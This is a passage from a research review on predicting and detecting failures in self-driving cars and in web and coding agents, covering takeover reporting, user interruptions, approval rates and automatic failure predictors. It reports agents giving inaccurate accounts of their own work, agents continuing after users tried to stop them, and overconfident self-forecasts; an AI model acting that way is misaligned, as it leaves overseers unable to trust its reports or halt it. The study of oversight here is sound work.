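One way to improve the labels is to find out why each takeover happened. *DRARL* (2025) tries to separate "casual" takeovers from real failures of the driving software. For each nearby road user, the method generates 1,000 possible future states and checks whether the actual outcome was extremely unlikely. In one example, a pedestrian who seemed about to give way suddenly sped up. The method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 video frames from casual takeovers (92.5%), although many of these frames were probably near-duplicates. Developers would also need to know how often it labels a real failure as casual, which is the more dangerous mistake.

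In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether the internal activations of VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, help predict its failures. When they defined failure as a planned path that was on average more than two metres from the human driver's, a predictor that used the activations had an AUROC of 0.868. A predictor that used only the car's motion, the planned path and the driving command, such as an instruction to turn, reached 0.924. Adding the activations to the second predictor didn't improve it.

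This is good news for anyone who wants to monitor a car without access to its software, as Kuhn and colleagues did. But the second predictor has an advantage because it uses the planned path, and the definition of failure depends on that same path. When Advani and colleagues used more physical definitions of failure, the second predictor's AUROC fell to 0.818 for touching the edge of the road and 0.703 for coming within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. These predictors therefore seem to predict disagreement with a human driver better than they predict danger.

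A predictor can also score well without being able to tell similar situations apart. When failure meant heading more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's direction, the AUROC was 0.922. But such failures were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a predictor that knew only the driving command reached 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of these failures happened, all the predictors performed close to chance. Within-task AUROC addresses the same problem for robots. A safety driver already knows that turns are risky and would want a warning about the particular turn that is about to go wrong.

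Like Hecker and colleagues, Advani and colleagues used recordings of human driving. They didn't test whether a planned path would have caused a collision if the car had followed it and other people had reacted.

### Counting takeovers in public

Takeovers are easier to count than to interpret. For years, California required companies to report them, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results annually. People used these results to judge whether the cars were safe. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticised Uber's robotaxi plans partly because Uber's partner Nuro had averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024.

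A fall like that could mean that the cars got worse or that they drove somewhere harder. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 2,000 miles on motorways and every 100 miles in a city centre. If it does 80% of its driving on motorways, it averages about 417 miles per takeover. If the company reduces that share to 50%, the average falls to about 190 miles, although the car is as good as before.

Company policy can have just as large an effect. One company may tell its safety drivers to take over near every school or ambulance, while another lets the car continue unless a collision seems likely. The first company will report more takeovers even if both use the same software. A new driver may also be more nervous than one who has watched the car handle the same junction many times. Publishing the counts could make testing more dangerous, because a company can improve its figures by asking drivers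 to wait longer before stepping in.

The legal definition also left room for judgement. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the car to leave autonomous mode. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a cautious takeover was required. Schwall and colleagues point out that their definition is broader because it includes takeovers for any reason. Rates based on the two definitions therefore can't be compared.

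The reports also left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as driving under a deployment permit, so a company could change its average by moving some of its testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which covers December 2024 to November 2025, warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

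California has now dropped this measure. The California DMV announced new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules require companies to report system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, and they expand collision reporting. The California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies stay the same, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

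California now requires companies to report a takeover only if the safety driver was responding to a malfunction or loss of function that prevented the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rule should reduce the penalty for caution, but someone still has to decide what caused each takeover. If a car misjudges a gap while all its parts are working, it isn't obvious whether it has malfunctioned.

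The change also removes most of the forecasts from the public record, since a safety driver who responds to a failed sensor is detecting a failure rather than predicting one. A machine can measure hard braking without anyone's opinion. Under the version proposed in February, companies would report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it slowed the car by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. But a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian won't appear in that count, or in the collision reports if the safety driver steers around the pedestrian in time.

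Replaying precautionary takeovers in simulation would reveal some of these cases. A regulator could ask companies to publish the number of simulated contacts and their assumptions about other road users, as Waymo partly did for 2019. The regulator would also need a way to check the simulator, because a company that assumes other road users react quickly will find fewer contacts.

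## Users who interrupt web and coding agents

People who ask a software agent to compare flights or fix a bug usually hope to do something else while it works, unlike safety drivers, whose job is to watch the road. Users can stop the agent at any time, and *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* examines when and why they do.

Its dataset, CowCorpus, covers 20 people who each did 20 tasks with an agent in their own web browser. The researchers set ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each click or text entry before carrying it out, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The paper counts 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human count is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages of 1.6 human steps per set task and 0.9 per chosen task, which would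 add up to about 500.

### Why people step in, and why they don't

The researchers grouped users by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they did it and whether they then handed control back. They describe four styles:

| Style | When the user steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The user tends to finish the task alone |
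| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | The user and the agent keep alternating |
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent works through to the end |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user gives control back to the agent |

These groups are rough descriptions rather than established types of user. The clustering method produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, and with 20 people, the groups average only five each.

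People stepped in for three main reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or kept repeating an action that did nothing. Others stepped in when the agent went against a preference, which they often hadn't mentioned. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think about the brand until the agent is about to pick one. People also helped with awkward pages, such as those with captchas or complicated drop-down menus. Some took control to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo, in tasks that had gone wrong before.

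Only the last of these is clearly a prediction that the agent will fail. A user who breaks a loop is probably predicting failure too, since they must doubt that the agent will get out of it alone. But the user buying toothpaste may have thought the agent could do the task, and someone who corrects a filter has noticed a mistake but may not expect it to make the run fail.

The AI company Anthropic has much more data on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorts 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 19%, users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of those suggests that they expected a failure. (Claude did the sorting, so the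 percentages are approximate.)

It is just as unclear why a user doesn't interrupt. They may trust the agent, not care much about the result, or be reading something else. The people in CowCorpus earned 50 cents per task, could try each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so they had little reason to step in when a run was going badly.

### Predicting the next interruption

The same researchers trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. Each model received the history of the run, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and output whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

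Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper. Gemma is an open model from Google, and the other two are commercial models from 2025 that had no special training for this task.

| Model | Steps predicted correctly | Interruptions caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no interruption" | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
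| Always predicts an interruption | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.151 |
| Gemma, untrained | 23.9% | 34 | 187 | 0.187 |
| Gemma, trained | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.303 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 | 0.262 |

The paper reports an improvement of 61.4–63.4% over untrained models, meaning percentage points of accuracy. Gemma improved by 61.4 points, mainly because the untrained version predicted an interruption at almost nine steps out of ten and the trained version predicted far fewer. The trained version was exactly as accurate as a model that never predicts an interruption, and it missed 29 of the 37 interruptions.

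The trained model looks better on the timing score, which the researchers designed because a prediction that is one step early is less bad than one that is ten steps early. For each real interruption, let $h$ be 1 if the model predicted it at exactly the right step and 0 if not, and let $d_i$ be the number of steps by which each earlier false alarm preceded it. The score is

$$\frac{\sigma\left(h-0.2\sum_i d_i^2\right)}{\sigma(1)},$$

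where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the user steps in at step 10, and the model predicts this correctly but also raised a false alarm at step 8. Then $h$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, so the score is $\sigma(0.2)/\sigma(1)$, or 0.75. With the false alarm at step 6 instead, it falls to 0.14. (The formula as printed would give 0.68 to a model that never predicts anything, but the paper lists 0 for that case, so the researchers must have scored misses in some other way.)

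This scoring method is reasonable for predictions of what the user will do but would be bad for failure forecasts. If the agent went wrong at step 6 and the user noticed only at step 10, an alarm at step 6 would have been the most useful one the model could give.

Like the failure predictors trained on robot supervisors' takeovers, these models learn not to flag problems that the user overlooks. The researchers made this worse by excluding hands-off users from both training and testing, because those users gave no interruptions to predict. This made sense for their purpose, but hands-off users most need a warning, and the models have learned nothing about runs that fail while nobody objects.

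The researchers also put their models into a working web agent, which then asked for help only when the models predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier agent. They rated qualities such as control and convenience, so the ratings don't show that the agent asked for help before it failed.

### When the agent should ask

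An agent can also ask for confirmation on a fixed schedule, without predicting what the user will do. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to work out the best schedule. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, from planning a trip to playing the cooking game Overcooked.

People usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, diagnosed the problem by going through the log from the beginning. They then corrected the first wrong step and waited while the agent redid the rest. People reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 runs and the correction stage in 33. In three Overcooked runs, people saw that something was wrong but never found the original error, because they had wrongly predicted that the agent would correct itself later.

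Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. Its inputs are the chance that each step succeeds and the time each stage takes. They assume that after one wrong step, every later step is wrong too.

Suppose an agent adds eight items to a shopping cart, takes 20 seconds per item and gets the second one wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 8, the earlier check wastes time. With the 87.5% success rate per step that Zhou and colleagues assumed for shopping, the agent would get all eight steps right only 34% of the time, so an extra check is usually worthwhile.

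They tested the schedule on 48 people using simulated agents with planted errors. It reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds, and 81% of people preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late.

The schedule uses only the agent's usual error rate, so nobody has to judge whether the current run is going wrong. That may be an advantage, because users' expectations could be poor. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and needed few checks, although real agents often failed at it. People who expected a question-answering model to be good at counting made a similar mistake.

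### Do users notice errors?

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that users always recognise an error when they check. Several experiments suggest this is too optimistic. In these experiments, researchers show people work that already contains an error and count how many find it, so the results measure detection rather than forecasting.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned people that these tests covered only basic functions, but people fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 defects with available results.

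Laziness explains little of this, because people did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. They often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. The user had to read the code carefully or enter a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

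Similar mistakes have reached the public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of reported incidents, describes an agent from the app-building company Lovable that wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw.

Dissanayake and colleagues also collected something close to a failure forecast. After each task, but before learning the result, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements. The rating covered their own corrections as well as the agent's work. People were almost as confident in bad code as in good code. In the first round of tasks, their ratings averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Across both rounds, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

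Before the second round, people saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence was no better calibrated. The improvement may also have come from getting used to the tasks.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't differ reliably between the two, so a system would have had little basis for inferring a user's doubt from them.

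Skill mattered too, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. In the lunar landings, by contrast, better players were hardly any better at forecasting, possibly because a programmer can find a defect by reading the code, whereas the students had to guess what an unfamiliar pilot would do next.

A recent failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

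People overseeing web agents also miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run several tasks at once with the agent Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the users noticed. Another user saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway. Counting interruptions would not have shown that this user had good reason to expect a failure.

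The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and had 12 other people use it to judge finished answers, half of them wrong. When people recognised a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. More worryingly, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The new display put green ticks next to requirements the agent believed it had met, even when it hadn't, which may have reassured people.

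These detection rates don't measure how sensitive a person's failure forecasts would be. Someone who knows that a coding agent often mishandles refunds could correctly expect the billing code to fail without finding the faulty line. To measure forecast sensitivity, the researchers would have had to ask people for forecasts while the agent was still working.

### Approving and interrupting in everyday use

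By default, many coding agents ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

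The company was promoting that check, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. The published results omit how many safe commands they refused, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. But the task was easier than forecasting, because the dangerous command was on the screen and testers only had to recognise it. The decline over a session suggests that many had stopped reading.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Rejecting a plan can be a forecast, since the work hasn't started, but the user may just prefer another approach. People may think harder about one plan than about the fiftieth command they're asked to approve. If so, the planning stage may be a better time to ask for a forecast.

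Experienced users also supervise differently. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

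Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is a sensible reading, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The data also don't include whether the interrupted turns would have failed, or how many failing turns nobody interrupted, so we can't tell whether experienced users are better at forecasting failures or just interrupt more.

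### What the user can see

Even an attentive user may have little to base a forecast on. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. To check whether the agents were on the right track, a user would have had to read as much text as a research paper contains, and doing so while the agents worked would have been even harder.

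Users can read a summary instead, but *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) warns that the agent's own report may be inaccurate. In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person believed the agent's report that it had put three items in a restaurant order, though there were only two. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch was the most frequent error in the runs they observed. In one run, the log recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th, so a forecast based on the log would be too optimistic.

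In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Supervising the agent helped them avoid manipulative page designs, but it was mentally demanding and could narrow their attention to what the agent was doing.

The agent's written reasoning might reveal confusion before its actions do, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

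Half of Claude Code's turns in Anthropic's data lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves users little time to notice a problem and react. The very longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a log for that long. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that users had little or no time to prevent the harm in 54 of 60 incidents, and that in 17 of 42 incidents, agents carried on after users tried to stop them. These incidents were bad enough for someone to report, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

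Passi and Singh argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent and the reliable agent's rare failures are harder to notice.

They suggest showing users a few signs that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. In a biology laboratory they studied, a researcher tested whether agents could analyse how fruit flies walk. He used a simple plot of the left and right front legs, whose movements should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and he can expect the later results to be wrong too. This check takes seconds and requires no log, but it can miss some errors. If an agent shifts every label by one video frame, the analysis will be wrong but the plot will still look normal.

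## Automatic failure predictors for language-model agents

Unlike most users, a program can read an agent's whole log as the agent works. Learned failure predictors for language-model agents output a failure score during a run, either after every step or at a few fixed points. When the score passes a threshold, the system can stop the run, restart it or alert the user.

### What the predictors read

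Most predictors use the log so far, which contains the agent's written reasoning, commands and tool outputs. For example, in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) trained simple text classifiers on either the last eight steps or the whole log, and computed a score after 10, 20 and 40 steps. Other predictors count things like error messages, repeated actions and different tools used. All of these also work for commercial agents whose developers keep the model private.

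Predictors that use internal activations need access to the model. After a step, they take the numbers the model computed for its latest piece of text and convert them into a probability of failure, using a formula with fitted weights. Rogers and colleagues did this at every time step for their robot arm, and the predicted probability of failure rose as the arm's chance of recovery fell.

The simplest method is to ask the agent, or another copy of the same model, how likely the run is to succeed. This needs no training data, but the answers tend to be far too optimistic.

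### Hard tasks and bad runs

Published predictors often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score this well just by recognising hard tasks, without detecting which runs are going wrong.

Their example uses two coding tasks from Django, a popular web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, and solved one of them nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and just states the task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for every run of the easier task and 0.9 for every run of the harder one. The ten failed runs and ten successful runs make 100 pairs:

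| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which run gets the higher risk score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | The failed one |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | Neither |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | Neither |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | The successful one |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because every run gets the same score. This predictor would be useless to someone watching the agent's fourth attempt at the harder task and wondering whether it will work.

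With more tasks, the pooled AUROC depends even less on individual runs. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.18. In a dataset with ten runs of each of 500 tasks, it was about 0.0007. Going from guessing to a perfect ranking within every task would add less than 0.0004 to that dataset's pooled AUROC, if the comparisons across tasks stayed the same.

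Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how well one could predict failure in 80,036 real coding runs using only the agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task. The pooled AUROC was 0.945. The best published predictor they found had a reported AUROC of 0.941, though on a different dataset.

A new task has no such record, but its description also helps predict whether an agent will fail. *Agent Psychometrics* describes a method that predicts success on individual coding tasks from features such as the issue text and the surrounding code. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on tasks it hasn't seen, without using any runs.

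They also tested a released predictor called EarlyEval. Before the agent had taken any steps, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was already as high as 0.72, all of which must have come from the task. By the end of the run, the pooled AUROC had reached 0.77, but the within-task AUROC was still below 0.58.

The same weakness affects predictions about models that reason through a problem without using tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published test that used a model's activations after only four tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, which is about chance. The activations apparently didn't help predict how a particular attempt would go, though they may contain a lot of information about the problem itself.

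A high pooled AUROC can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent or which agent to use, but it isn't evidence that the predictor can identify when to interrupt a run.

### What the run itself adds

In the first few steps, the run adds very little. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the within-task AUROC of early predictors at about 0.50 to 0.55, whether they used the log or the model's activations. It rose later in the 80,036 coding runs, which came from three Llama 3 models:

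| What the predictor has seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No steps, only the agent's record on the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Each row covers only the runs that lasted that long, so part of the rise could come from short runs dropping out. The within-task figure still rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten when the researchers followed the same 63,657 runs throughout.

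Failures seem to be harder to predict when the agent is stronger. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much stronger coding model, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from step 2 to step 20. In a third dataset with 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. These models also differ in other ways, so greater ability may not be the cause. One plausible explanation is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while strong ones write sensible code that misses a requirement. If so, failures would be harder to predict in today's agents, which are far stronger than Llama 3.

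Shi and Assunção found similar results with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model tried each of 500 coding tasks once. A score based only on how many other models failed the task had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that used the log reached about 0.62.

Shi and Assunção also compared runs of the same task by different models. The predictors ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time when the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but only 42% of the time when the reverse had happened. They seem to have inferred from the log which model was working, although they weren't given that information, so a within-task comparison has to hold the agent fixed as well as the task. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the task's difficulty and the model's ability, reading the log did not measurably improve the predictions.

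In a smaller dataset with repeated runs by two Llama models, the same model often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. These differences between runs of the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, but the predictors couldn't tell which attempts at a task would succeed. We don't know whether they missed signs of the outcome or whether it was still undecided at the cutoff.

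In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) got much better results by training a predictor on labelled runs of the same task. They ran each model 50 times on each task in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only the tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They trained simple classifiers on about 33 finished runs of a task to sort its other finished runs into successes and failures. The best classifier's average within-task AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and model.

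They also trained a version for runs still in progress, which stopped a run only when the predicted chance of success went above 90% or below 10%. It stopped 45% of the customer-service runs early and predicted 84% of those outcomes correctly. For function calling, it stopped 37% of runs and was right on 90% of them. On medical diagnosis, its accuracy was close to chance. These accuracies are hard to compare with a within-task AUROC, because always predicting success would be right 90% of the time on a task that the agent solves in 45 of 50 runs.

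Still, this is good evidence that runs can contain useful warning signs. The predictor had the advantage of being tested on tasks that were in its training data, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues deliberately removed by testing only on new tasks. The people who predicted a question-answering model also improved a lot when they practised on the same question. Labelled runs of the same task are easy to get while training an agent, which may attempt each task 8 or 16 times, but a user with a new bug to fix has none.

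### How good a predictor must be to save computing costs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test whether a predictor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55, which is better than guessing, could reduce wasted computation. They gave a simulated system a fixed token budget to solve as many coding tasks as possible, and let it stop runs that looked likely to fail.

Choosing the right tasks helped much more than stopping bad runs. With a limit of two million tokens, a system that favoured tasks it could probably solve using few tokens completed 162 on average, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. An ideal system that knew every task's success rate would have completed 173. On another model's runs, adding a real failure predictor to this kind of system made no significant difference.

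The researchers then simulated predictors with a known within-task AUROC after five steps to find out how good a predictor must be for early stopping to help. The threshold was about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 with five million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect predictor didn't help until the budget was above ten million tokens.

The requirement is so high partly because stopping a run that would have failed saves only its remaining tokens, while stopping one that would have succeeded loses the solution and the tokens already used. A system that already picks its tasks well also has fewer failing runs to stop. These thresholds apply only when the goal is to save computation. A false alarm may matter much less when the predicted failure would delete someone's files.

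### Agents forecasting their own success

Agents' own forecasts could be useful if models had some insight into their weaknesses. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult coding tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but couldn't run or change it. It made forecasts before the work started, at three points during the run, and after seeing the finished patch.

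The table shows the average stated probability of success. Some figures come from adding the paper's overconfidence scores to the actual success rates.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

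Gemini succeeded in 22% of its runs, but after seeing the finished patches it predicted a 77% success rate. All three models became less confident during the run, but their confidence fell by about as much in successful runs as in failing ones, so the drop didn't help identify which runs would fail. They became much more confident again once they saw a finished patch.

The forecasts made before the run had slightly higher AUROCs (0.53 to 0.64) than those made afterwards (0.51 to 0.58), although the differences could be due to chance. If the effect is real, one reason may be that a plausible patch raises a model's confidence even when the patch is wrong. In one case, a model gave a failing one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs instead, it found that the program would still leave out the new field and lowered its estimate to 25%.

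Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but they remained too optimistic. Even with the bug-hunting instructions, the forecasts made before and after the run had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77 (lower is better). Always forecasting the model's actual success rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23, so a user who knew that rate would have been better off relying on it instead of the agent's forecasts.

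Each model tried each task only once, so these results can't show whether a model could recognise its own bad runs. A forecast made before the run can reflect only how hard the task looks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their probability of success after every tool call while they worked on a task. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, unlike the copies that watched a run in the other experiment. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up.

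Experiencing failure helped some models more than others. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each model received nine coding jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and about half the jobs were too hard for it. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer jobs and made more money, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident and roughly broke even.

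### Can people do more than recognise hard tasks?

A human forecaster can also score well by knowing what an agent is bad at. Someone who has seen a coding agent struggle with time zones may predict failure after reading only the report of a time zone bug, and be right most of the time. They could still have no idea which of the agent's attempts to fix that bug will work.

Most experiments with human forecasters can't distinguish this from noticing a run going wrong:

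| Experiment | What changed from one forecast to the next | Can it rule out recognising hard tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar landings | The landing, with the same game and pilot | Mostly |
| Questions about pictures | The question or the picture | No, because there was no run to watch |
| Video clips without an ending | The whole scene | No |
| Robot-arm takeovers | The run, with the same robot and task | No, because takeovers hide the outcome |
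| Traffic clips | The scene, and how much of it people had seen | Partly |

The lunar landings provide the best evidence. The students predicted each pilot's landings better than chance, and every landing was an attempt at the same game. Some landings may have started from more difficult positions, so a better test would repeat each starting position several times. But recognising difficult starts seems unlikely to explain, on its own, why the students did so much better with the human pilot than with the AI.

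In the traffic experiment, people's scores rose when the same scenes were cut off closer to their end. A busy junction is just as busy four seconds before a crash as one second before it, so the improvement must have come mainly from what people saw happening. But at any single cutoff, they could have been recognising dangerous types of scene.

By contrast, feedback in the question-answering experiment improved people's predictions only because they learned which pictures and questions the model often got wrong. This kind of knowledge would help someone decide whether to give an agent a task, but not when to stop it.

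For web and coding agents, the evidence comes mostly from interruptions and from people checking work that already contained errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as a plausible patch had made some models more confident.

### A fair comparison

To compare people with predictors fairly, researchers would need recordings of repeated runs of the same tasks, with nobody intervening. Such recordings already exist. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a public dataset with ten runs of each of 500 coding tasks for each of two models. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports on four models that each tried 50 coding tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the tests, so whether an agent submits its work is a weak sign of whether it succeeded.

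Every forecaster should state a probability of failure before the first step, using only the task description, and again at each cutoff. The improvement after the first forecast would show how much information the run added. People and predictors should be given the same log, because a predictor with access to the model's activations has information that no user would have.

The cutoffs should come after a fixed number of steps. If they come a quarter of the way through each run, a forecaster who has seen ten steps can work out that the run lasted about 40, and long runs often fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one predictor had an AUROC of 0.63 with a 25% cutoff but only 0.57 when it saw a similar number of steps without this clue to the run's length. Kaddour and colleagues used percentage cutoffs, and the lunar-landing experiment used them more loosely.

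It's harder to decide how much experience the predictors and people should each have. Predictors may train on thousands of runs, while a person can study only a few. One solution is to test two versions of the predictor, one given all the available data and one given only the few labelled runs that people see. Gill and colleagues have shown that their predictor can learn something from as few as one success and one failure on a new task.

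A person who sees several runs of one task may learn the correct solution from an early run and use it to judge the later ones. Showing each person only one run per task avoids this, but then comparing runs of the same task means comparing forecasts by different people, some of whom are generally more pessimistic than others. Researchers could reduce the effect of these differences in pessimism by having several people judge every run and averaging their forecasts.

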